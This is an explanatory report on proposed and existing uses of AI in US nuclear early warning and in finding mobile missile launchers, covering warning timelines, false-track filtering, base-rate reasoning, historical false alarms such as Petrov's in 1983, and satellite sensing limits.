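# AI for nuclear early warning and target identification under human decision

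## What must a nuclear force be able to do, and where could AI help?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack. Strategists have worried since the 1950s that an enemy who could destroy all of a country's weapons in a surprise attack would have no retaliation to fear. A deterrent force must therefore be capable of a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that remain after an enemy's first attack. Survivability is the likelihood that the weapons and their command system remain usable after that attack. Counterforce attacks threaten that survivability by targeting an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

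Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both efforts because seeing an attack coming and finding an opponent's hidden weapons depend largely on interpreting sensor data quickly. The United States, whose nuclear command system is unusually well documented in public, wants more AI in that system while leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president.

### How the weapons survive

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) silo is hardened with concrete and steel, so an attacker must land a warhead very close to it to destroy the missile, but the silo cannot move and its location is known. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, has little protection by comparison and survives by moving and hiding. Submarines hide in the open ocean. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they need enough warning for their crews to take off or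 disperse to other airfields before the attack arrives.

These differences determine which weapons put a leader under time pressure. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) examined the problem in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon that Congress had called for. They judged US submarines on patrol highly survivable and thought that bombers could relocate if warning came early enough. Silo missiles were the problem, because the United States can detect an attack on them but cannot move them to safety. The study also describes how quickly a mobile force's exposure can change. If US intelligence learned that North Korea was about to send its launchers out of garrison to dispersed positions, American leaders might believe that a counterforce strike would work far better immediately than a few hours later.

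To have a good chance of destroying every launcher, an attacker needs a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose a country has 20 launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82 percent. In practice, the outcomes may not be independent, since one sensor failure could spare many launchers at once and one intelligence breakthrough could expose them all. Better target-finding matters so much to states with small forces because a modest gain against each target can make a large difference to whether they have any launchers left to retaliate.

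The United States has a wide margin against a disarming strike. Chambers and colleagues thought that only Russia had enough weapons to contemplate one, and that it would almost certainly fail without a dramatic improvement in tracking submarines. China's margin is narrower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, records the view that American use of AI on sensor data and images could threaten China's mobile missiles, and that China's submarines are noisier and easier to find. Some participants suspected that China was building up its nuclear forces partly because it worried about their survivability.

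### The system between the sensor and the missile

Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that carry warning to leaders and orders to forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in American NC3, and cites a budget projection of $154 billion to sustain and modernise it from 2025 through 2034.

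Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the Pentagon's five functions for NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them day to day. They also describe the "always/never" rule that governs NC3. The military must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, whatever the damage, and must never allow an unauthorized or accidental launch or detonation. These requirements conflict because a change that makes launching faster and more certain can also make a mistaken launch easier. Any use of AI in NC3 has to meet both requirements.

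### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch against the United States. The timeline is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned for years against hair-trigger alert.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume and sends the data to warning centres |
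| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
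| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with codes; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The president has seven of the 30 minutes to decide. US procedure calls for two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, to support an attack assessment, but on Blair's timings the radar evidence arrives while the president is already deliberating.

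Other estimates range from somewhat longer to much shorter. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate paper on the authority to launch, reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates 2 to 3 minutes at best. The estimates presumably differ because they assume different amounts of time for checking the warning and launching the missiles.

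A shorter flight leaves even less time. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in half the time of an ICBM from Russia, which would be about 15 minutes. In Blair's sequence, the president's briefing ends after 10 minutes, and the first missile leaves its silo 5 minutes after the president chooses. Those steps alone would take the whole flight. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) also puts the warning time for regional, submarine-launched and hypersonic missiles at only minutes. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected until they hit their targets.

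A leader has to decide within these minutes only if the country plans to launch on warning, that is, to fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. (Many writers call this "launch under attack", though Hays uses that phrase only for a launch after the first detonations.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out that waiting gives a president more time and lowers the risk of retaliating in response to a false alarm, but it means absorbing a catastrophe first.

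Analysts disagree about how much pressure a president would feel. Critics of prompt launch cite false alarms from the Cold War. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario into the live warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false missile warnings. Chambers and colleagues reply that staff recognised every such error before the president had to make a decision, and that several US administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. They think the pressure would be high only if a massive attack on US forces looked likely to succeed. They still want to keep the option to launch on warning, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the silo missiles on the ground has less reason to try. On either side's account, the more of a force that can survive an attack, the less a leader needs to decide within the half hour. AI that protects the forces might therefore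 give a leader more time than AI that speeds up the warning.

### What machine learning does

This field has used automation for as long as it has had missiles. In the 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, to connect air-defence centres with the interceptors and missiles they controlled. Traditional software follows rules that people wrote. A simplified warning rule might tell the program to report a possible launch if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, stays above it for a certain number of seconds and climbs. An engineer can trace an alert to the conditions that triggered it.

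Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. To build a system that finds missile launchers in satellite images, engineers collect many images that people have labelled "launcher" or "not a launcher". A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For each new image, the model returns a label and a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.92". People choose the score at which the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more real launchers but also mistakenly flags more lorries. The score depends on patterns in the training examples and need not equal the probability that a launcher is there.

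This approach is attractive because it can pick up patterns that no engineer could have written down as a rule. The Federation of American Scientists lists three weaknesses, which come from the same reliance on learned patterns: it needs a lot of data, even experts often cannot explain its answers, and it performs poorly when real conditions differ from those in training. The last weakness is important here because nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to use missile tests, exercises and simulations instead.

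Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude also learn from examples, but they produce text rather than a label. They can summarise reports, draft options or answer questions, but they sometimes state falsehoods fluently. An analyst can catch a wrong label by comparing it with the image. Checking a page of plausible advice takes longer, and a president with seven minutes to decide would not have time to do it.

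### Where AI could enter the chain

The proposals cover nearly every step of the sequence. For warning, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to combine readings from several kinds of sensor to cut false alarms, confirm threats sooner and tell warheads from decoys. Image classifiers could search for launchers and other military hardware. In strike planning, software could reorder a target list as new reports come in. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would like to bring a president options within minutes of a request, instead of the couple of hours the work might otherwise take.

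Some uses would protect a country's own forces. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a report on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers, describes proposals to predict equipment failures, watch for cyberattacks and pick the fastest secure route for a launch order when an enemy has compromised part of the network. The Federation's workshop also raised the possibility that China could use AI to track the American sensors looking for its launchers and keep the launchers hidden. At the end of the chain, software might advise leaders by summarising a crisis, comparing responses or predicting what the opponent will do.

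Participants in the workshop considered maintenance the safest of these uses and put planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. They worried most about uses where stakes are high, real data are scarce and people have little chance to check the output. They also placed early warning among the low-stakes uses, which is hard to reconcile with those concerns. That placement makes sense for the rule-based software that merges data streams today, but much less for a learned model whose score reaches a president six minutes before the deadline.

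The officers on the panel were confident that none of this would affect the decision itself. "There will always be that human in the loop," said Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, meaning that nothing happens until a person, in this case the president, approves it. The claim examined here is that AI can improve warning, targeting, planning, protection and advice while people keep the decision. Either part of that claim can fail on its own. A system might give accurate results but leave the person deciding with nothing to do but agree, or a president might exercise entirely free judgment on the basis of a bad classification. Faster analysis also might not give leaders more time. Some workshop participants feared that AI would encourage quicker decisions and raise the tempo of a conflict, which would cancel out the time it saved.

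### How far adoption has gone

Public evidence suggests that AI has made less progress in nuclear systems than the enthusiasm for it implies. Scharre and Depp (2026) describe nuclear AI as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They report some progress in NC3 cybersecurity, but find that the department is focused on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and discusses the advances AI might bring as future possibilities. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists found in 2025 that rule-based AI was already helping to fuse warning data. It thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether anyone was considering language models. It also found that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

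Saltini and colleagues go further and call it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Their evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. They cite statements by Strategic Command about its plans, along with agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let nuclear laboratories and the Department of Energy test their models. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the warning system. The agreements show that the nuclear establishment is interested in language models, but not that NC3 contains one.

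Hays notes that the Pentagon classifies the directives under which it certifies NC3 systems, so outsiders cannot check what standard a machine-learning component would have to meet, or whether one has met it. Even less is publicly known about other countries' systems. Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 as simpler than the American or Russian systems and free of Cold War hardware, which would let China adopt new technology faster, but there is little public information on whether it has. Rivals could also use AI outside nuclear command systems. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, warned in August that adversaries could use AI to speed up targeting and strengthen cyberattacks in ways that leave leaders less time to decide.

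## Can AI make missile warning faster and more reliable?

More is publicly known about machine learning in missile warning than in any other part of the American nuclear system. The US Space Force, which runs the country's warning satellites, accepted new software for processing their data in September 2025, and the company that wrote it credits AI with part of the improvement. What AI can add depends first on what the sensors detect and when, because software can only analyse data it has received.

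### How satellites and radars detect an attack

The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for roughly three to five minutes and leave a plume of hot gas that glows in infrared. Some warning sensors watch wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb. The absorption hides the missile at first, but it also hides much of the warm ground, so the plume stands out against a fairly dark background once the missile climbs above the clouds. Many warning satellites sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they circle the Earth once a day and can watch the same region continuously. They have a poor view of the far north. The United States planned polar satellites to cover it, but the Space Force now wants to cancel them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*.

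Computers on the ground turn the satellite's readings into a warning in several steps:

1. They subtract the background they expect from the ground, clouds and sunlight.
2. They mark any remaining point that is brighter than a chosen threshold.
3. They link points from successive readings into a track, which shows how the source is moving.
4. They compare the track's speed, direction and brightness with those of known missiles.
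5. They estimate where the missile took off and where it is heading, and a crew judges whether to report an attack.

When the engines stop, the plume disappears. The warheads coasting through space are far cooler, so a satellite built to detect plumes loses track of them. By then its data show that something large took off and roughly which way it went, but only the approximate target.

Ground radars track the rest of the flight. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so an echo that returns after 20 milliseconds came from an object about 3,000 kilometres away. A computer can use repeated measurements to work out the object's speed and path, and then where it will land. The Earth's curve limits how early a radar can detect the object. An object 3,000 kilometres away has to be nearly 800 kilometres up before it rises above the radar's horizon, which is why the radars appear so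 late in Blair's timeline.

Military planners call the American two-sensor rule dual phenomenology, because the evidence must come from two different physical effects. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile's plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo along a missile's path. An old satellite or a piece of debris reflects radar pulses but has no burning engine for an infrared sensor to detect. Two infrared satellites would offer less protection than a satellite and a radar, because the same fire or reflection might trigger a false alarm in both satellites.

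Such confusions are routine. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026), which reports the retirement of the last two Defense Support Program satellites, notes that the satellites, which the United States began launching in 1970, also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Even perfect agreement between sensors can't establish what a rocket is for. A rocket carrying a weather satellite has a real plume and returns a real radar echo, so both sensors would correctly detect a launch, but someone would still have to work out whether it was an attack.

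### Finding faint launches without drowning in false ones

Machine learning could help at each of the steps above, starting with finding faint missile plumes. The sensors on America's next warning satellites are meant to detect newer missiles that burn faster and dimmer than older ones, according to the manufacturer's description in I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication.

Lowering the brightness threshold would catch more of these missiles but also produce more false detections. Suppose a sensor has a million pixels and the random noise in each follows a bell curve. With the threshold at three standard deviations above the average, noise alone would push about 1,350 pixels over it in every image. At five standard deviations, noise would push at least one pixel over the threshold in only about one image in three or four, but the system would miss the dimmer plumes.

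One way around this is to combine images before making a decision. If software adds up 25 images along the path a missile would take, the plume's signal grows 25-fold while random noise grows only 5-fold, so the plume stands out five times as clearly. The software doesn't know the path in advance, so it has to try a great many. It also has to know what the background normally looks like, because clouds and glare are not random noise. A machine-learning model can help with both by learning how real missiles move and how real backgrounds change.

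The next job is to discard false tracks, which are apparent missiles that computers have pieced together from something else. In 2023 Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Crews routinely dismiss these, so they are far less serious than a false alarm that reaches a president, but they still take up attention. Better sensors will not solve the problem. "As sensors get more sensitive, the more false tracks we get," John Stengel of the defence company Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024.

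Northrop developed a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. Sodders reports that, in a study with more than 100,000 tracks, the program showed it could cut false tracks by 80 percent without losing any real events. At the 2023 rate, that would leave about 240 false tracks for every real one.

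The 80 percent figure is impressive, but the claim about real events matters more, and the evidence for it may be weaker than it sounds. Sodders does not say how many real events the study included. If they were as rare as in daily operations, 100,000 tracks would have included only about 83. A filter that misses 3 percent of real missiles would still have about an 8 percent chance of catching all 83. That would be too weak a test for a warning system, although the study may have included many more real launches.

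Reliability also depends on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes a tool that reduces the number of false events crews see. Stengel describes one that marks a doubtful track but still shows it to the operator. Hiding the track saves more work than showing it, but is less safe because the software might hide a real missile without anyone noticing.

The Space Force expected to accept the program for operations by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start date, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it entered service. Agahi, writing in 2026, cites only the development work of 2024. Northrop designed the program for the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the current generation of warning satellites, and newer software has since taken over some of that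 work.

### Recognising missiles and broken sensors

Once a track looks real, software can compare it with a library of earlier launches. Each type of missile has its own pattern of brightness, acceleration and burn time, so a match can suggest whether the missile is short-range or able to cross an ocean. The Space Force has hired Lockheed Martin to write algorithms that identify missile types in data from the next satellites, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Receives Space Force OPIR Data Exploitation Technology Transition Contract*.

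The model's accuracy depends on which weapons are in its library. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when a country modifies a weapon or builds a new one, Northrop has to add it to the training scenarios. Until then, the model could reject it as a false track or mistake it for something already in the library.

Machine learning can also monitor the sensors for faults. Agahi points out that equipment faults have caused several nuclear false alarms and that software could look for unusual readings that suggest a fault. The closest public demonstration used weather satellites. Aerospace Corporation (2024), a non-profit research organisation, trained its fault-detection software on data from one satellite and demonstrated it on two. The software combines several detection models to reduce false reports of faults.

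Warning satellites may soon need fault-spotting software. The Pentagon is building a network of hundreds of small satellites in low orbit to detect and follow missiles. Operators were highly likely to discover critical defects only after launch, according to an internal Space Force document from January 2026 described in *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Fault-spotting software would help, though it would have little record of how a healthy satellite of this type behaves.

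### What the Space Force has put into service

The system that entered service in 2025, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), is the ground system that processes data from the infrared satellites and will eventually control them too. On September 23, 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's second delivery, which added new data-processing software to hardware the squadron had accepted in April 2024. Space Operations Command, which the squadron belonged to, said the new software would work faster and more accurately.

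SciTec, the company that wrote the software, makes the strongest claims. SciTec (2025) said it had put "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning AI and machine learning at every level of the software, and that this and other improvements were "dramatically increasing" sensitivity. It said crews could detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. An officer quoted by Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, also claimed faster detection and longer tracking. Neither he nor SciTec gave figures. The two Space Force announcements do not mention machine learning, so it is impossible to tell how much of any improvement comes from AI and how much from newer computers and conventional signal processing.

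FORGE is also unfinished. It won't fully replace the older ground system for strategic warning until its command-and-control part is fielded, which officials expected to happen in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* cites the company as saying that FORGE already takes in data from another infrared satellite, which the Space Force launched in 2022.

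FORGE mostly deals with one kind of sensor, but the Pentagon also wants software that combines data from many kinds. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, was inviting companies to propose such a system. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for AI that can merge satellite images, live video, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The system must show results within five seconds of receiving the data, with a goal of two seconds, and handle bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute. It must also distinguish objects that are very close together, even when the data are poor.

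Some of the requirements concern trust more than speed. Each alert must come with a confidence score and a record of the data behind it, and vendors must document their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. The alerts must support workflows with or without a person approving each step. This is a request for proposals, so it does not show that anyone has built a system that meets these requirements. The project description does not mention nuclear warning. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) connects the project with missile defence, where crews have to decide quickly how to use a limited supply of interceptors. The same picture could also be used for nuclear warning, but that would be a separate decision.

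### How many minutes could this save?

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued for speed in a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, saying that every minute staff spend working out what is happening leaves the president a minute less to decide what to do.

Blair's timeline gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If software eliminated the three minutes between the satellite's detection and the warning teams' report, and nothing else changed, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. The NTI estimates that a president would have only two or three minutes, and the same saving would at least double that. The actual gain would be smaller in both cases, because people would still have to look at the software's result.

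Most of the remaining delay comes from steps that faster data processing wouldn't shorten. Officers still have to reach and brief the president, and even a five-second fusion engine would have to wait for the missiles to rise above the radar's horizon. It might even widen the gap between the first alarm and the confirmation, so the president would worry about an attack for longer without any more evidence that it was real.

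### What is a single alert worth?

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate sensor can be wrong nearly every time it reports one. How common an event is before any alert is considered is called its base rate. The figures that follow illustrate its effect and do not describe any real system.

Suppose that the chance of an attack during a given check is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the checks when there is no attack. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

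(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent

In 10 million checks there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would report 99 of them, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The next table shows what happens when a warning requires a second sensor with the same accuracy.

| What raises the warning | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that a warning is real |
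|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors, when the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

An independent second sensor repeats, by chance, only one in a thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. Nearly all the improvement comes from this low repeat rate, and a small overlap between the sensors' mistakes removes most of it. Even if the second sensor repeated only one in a hundred of the first's false alarms, a warning from both sensors would have about a 50 percent chance of being real.

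By the same calculation, if machine learning removed 80 percent of the first sensor's false alarms, as Northrop hopes to do with false tracks, the chance that an alert from that sensor alone was real would rise from 1 percent to about 5 percent. An independent second sensor would raise it far more.

Feeding both sensors through one model creates this danger. The satellite and the radar may fail for different physical reasons, but a flaw in the model could affect how it interprets data from both. For example, the training data for both sensors might leave out the same unusual conditions. More subtly, the model might learn to treat a radar echo as more likely wherever the satellite has reported a launch. It might then accept a weak echo that it would otherwise have rejected, and the radar would seem to confirm the satellite's alarm independently when it had not.

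Fusion also has advantages. A combined model can check whether the satellite and radar tracks fit a single flight path, and reject the alarm if they don't. A sensible design would have separate software assess each sensor's data first, then show the crew both results alongside the combined assessment. If the combined assessment disagreed with the separate ones, the crew would know that something needed checking.

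No public evidence shows that American warning data already pass through one shared model, but the supply of software is becoming more concentrated. In August 2026 SciTec, which wrote FORGE's infrared processing software, won a contract worth about $94 million to modernise ground radars around a common design, its parent company Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced. One company can build two independent systems, but the Space Force would need to check that they do not share code, training data or assumptions that could make them fail together.

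The base rate can also change quickly. If a crisis raised the prior chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the same alert from a single sensor would have about a 50 percent chance of being real, even though the sensor was no more accurate. Someone has to estimate that prior from political and military events, and as Agahi argues, an AI system may lack the context to do so. The crew will therefore find a confidence score hard to interpret unless they know what prior, if any, the software assumes.

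### Would better classification have caught the Cold War's false alarms?

The best-known false alarms had quite different causes, and a better classifier would have helped with only some of them.

On October 5, 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported what looked like a large missile attack. It had detected the moon rising over Norway. The moon is so far away that a radar echo takes about two and a half seconds to return, much longer than an echo from any missile. By then the radar had sent out more pulses, and the system could match the late echo to one of those pulses, as if it had returned quickly. Officers had good reason to doubt the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

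Better classification would have caught this false alarm. Astronomers can predict exactly where the moon will be, so engineers can write a rule to ignore it without using machine learning. A learned model might have made the same mistake, because the radar was so new that the model's training data might not have included a moonrise.

On November 9, 1979, a false alarm began in the computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) when a test scenario of a full Soviet attack ran on the live system. Missiles appeared on screens there and at other command posts. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers ended the alarm after checking the satellites and radars directly and finding that they were detecting nothing.

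A classifier trained to recognise attacks could well have made this worse, because the scenario was supposed to look like a real attack and a good classifier should have identified it as one. A reliable label showing that the data came from a test would have helped. The risk remains, because warning software has to learn partly from simulated attacks. DIU favours vendors who can generate or use such data, and it requires outputs to show where their data came from. That requirement protects against this kind of error if the label stays attached all the way to the screen.

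NORAD sent other command posts messages that normally reported zero missiles, so that the posts could check that the link was working. In June 1980 a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment replaced some of the zeros with twos, and screens showed first a couple of missiles and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines, although once again the sensors had detected nothing.

Better reading of satellite or radar data could not have prevented this, because the error entered afterwards. Fault-monitoring software might have detected that the numbers fluctuated and differed between command posts. An ordinary error-detecting code would probably have caught the error more cheaply. The sender calculates a short number from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This works as long as the fault occurs after the sender's calculation.

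### The night Petrov doubted the computer

The 1983 alarm is the hardest test for AI, because the sensor, the computer and the confidence rating all indicated an attack. Soon after midnight on September 26, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

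The satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov later recalled that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. His job was to pass the assessment to his superiors, who could inform the Soviet leadership. Soviet ground radars could not yet check the warning, because real missiles would still have been below their horizon.

Petrov knew that an American first strike would presumably involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and relatively untested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain, and he had to wait minutes to find out that no missiles were coming.

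Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising plume would appear against black space. That night, the satellite, the sun and some high clouds lined up and made reflected sunlight look like missile plumes, which caused the false alarm. Petrov received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

Messmer may overstate Petrov's role in crediting him with saving the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation. Petrov had no authority to launch, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for radar data. But he did keep a false report from reaching leaders who already feared an American attack and would have had only minutes to judge the report.

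A modern classifier might have rejected the reflections, since sunlight on a cloud should not accelerate and change brightness as a missile plume does. But it would have needed training on examples of that lighting or a good simulation of it. The Soviet system had been operating for only about a year, and its designers had evidently not prepared for this alignment. A learned model that had not been trained on it could have made the same mistake with as much confidence.

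In terms of Bayes' rule, Petrov judged that a warning of only five missiles would be unlikely even if the United States were attacking, because he expected a real attack to look different. A programmer could write that judgment into a system, but it would then be a fixed assumption about the enemy's plans. An enemy who wanted to begin with a handful of missiles, perhaps to destroy command posts or blind the radars, would benefit from it. Petrov could weigh the small number together with everything else he knew about the system and the situation.

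### Can a model learn from attacks that never happened?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written widely on military AI, argued against Mineiro in the debate that Breaking Defense covered. He objected mainly that nobody has a training set for nuclear war. A system might work well for years in peacetime, leading people to trust it too much, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. He pointed out that self-driving cars have abundant real data and still hit parked vehicles.

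Most of the individual tasks in missile warning have real training data. A missile's engine produces the same kind of plume in a test as in a war, and countries regularly test long-range missiles and launch satellites. Warning satellites also collect images all day that a model can use to learn about clouds and glare. Recent wars have added many launches under combat conditions. SBIRS gave warning of hundreds of missiles in 2024 alone, according to the manufacturer's account in I-Connect007. Northrop trained its false-track software on real data of this kind.

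Data from combat, tests and space launches are well suited to detecting a launch but much less suited to recognising a nuclear attack. Most of the combat data come from missiles with less than intercontinental range. Tests and space launches usually involve one rocket at a time, often from a familiar site and after an announcement. In a large attack, hundreds of plumes might overlap while the enemy jammed radars, attacked satellites or set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. A model's record on single launches would give little idea of how it would perform under those conditions.

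Simulation can fill some of this gap. Engineers can combine recordings of single launches into a mass attack, remove a satellite and add interference. But they can only simulate effects they have thought of, and both the moonrise of 1960 and the reflections of 1983 surprised the people who built the systems. The quality of existing simulations is also a concern. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reported that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had warned of gaps in the models used to assess new missile interceptors against evolving threats. That warning was about missile defence, but a simulation for training warning software would need to represent many of the same enemy missiles and countermeasures.

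New satellites add to the difficulty because a different sensor, orbit or viewing angle changes how a plume and its background look, which makes examples from the old satellites a less reliable guide. Running new software alongside the existing system for a year or more, without letting it affect warnings, would give it a full cycle of seasons and sun angles to learn from. This would also show how often the software raised false alarms in peacetime, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often the software would miss part of a mass attack.

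## How well can AI find and identify missile launchers?

A launcher parked under trees is harder to detect than a missile in flight because it has no hot plume and its crew is trying to hide it. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) reports that by 2020 the United States, China and Russia were all spending much more on tracking mobile military targets, although China was mainly interested in ships and aircraft. Software can now search satellite images far faster than people can, but there is much less evidence that it can identify nuclear launchers and track them long enough for an attack.

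### From an object to a target

An attacker must complete four tasks before it can aim at a mobile launcher. Detection means noticing an object, such as a long vehicle on a forest road. Classification means deciding what type of object it is, such as a missile launcher or a fuel tanker. Identification means establishing that the launcher carries a nuclear missile. Tracking means following the launcher as it moves, so the attacker still knows where it is an hour later.

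Image software is best at detection and classification, because a picture shows size and shape. Identification usually needs other evidence. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe China's regional ballistic missiles as dual-capable, or able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Satellite images cannot show which warhead is inside. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, argues more broadly that vehicles differ mainly in their purpose, which pictures show poorly. An experienced analyst can often work out that purpose from the guards, fences and fuel lorries around a vehicle. Today's models may be better at this than those of 2019, but there seems to be no published test on nuclear launchers.

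Failures at each task add up. If an attacker succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of the four, it gets a usable location for about 66 percent of the launchers (0.9^4). To reach the 99 percent chance per launcher in the earlier example of 20 launchers, it would need to succeed about 99.75 percent of the time at every task, even if its weapons never missed.

### What each sensor contributes

Optical satellites take the pictures that are easiest to interpret. Fetter and Sankaran report that the company Planet has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. It also has 21 larger satellites that can photograph a given place about six times a day at half a metre. A launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide would fill about 4 pixels in the coarser images and about 240 in the sharper ones. The coarser images might show that something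 had arrived in a clearing, and the sharper ones might also show that it was carrying a long tube. All these satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur together about 30 percent of the time over land.

Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar satellite combines the echoes it collects along a stretch of its orbit, which makes its images as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. It can scan a wide area coarsely or hold its beam on a small area for more detail. The Finnish company ICEYE has radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimetres and cost only $5 million to $10 million each. But metal vehicles often appear in radar images as clusters of bright points, which makes them harder for people and software to classify than in a photograph.

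Some radars can also detect movement, because an echo from a moving vehicle returns at a slightly different frequency from an echo off the ground. Measuring the difference from orbit is hard because the satellite travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second and the launcher at perhaps 15 metres a second. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has nevertheless detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour. The signal disappears when the vehicle stops, so the radar has to switch to taking images the moment a launcher pulls off the road.

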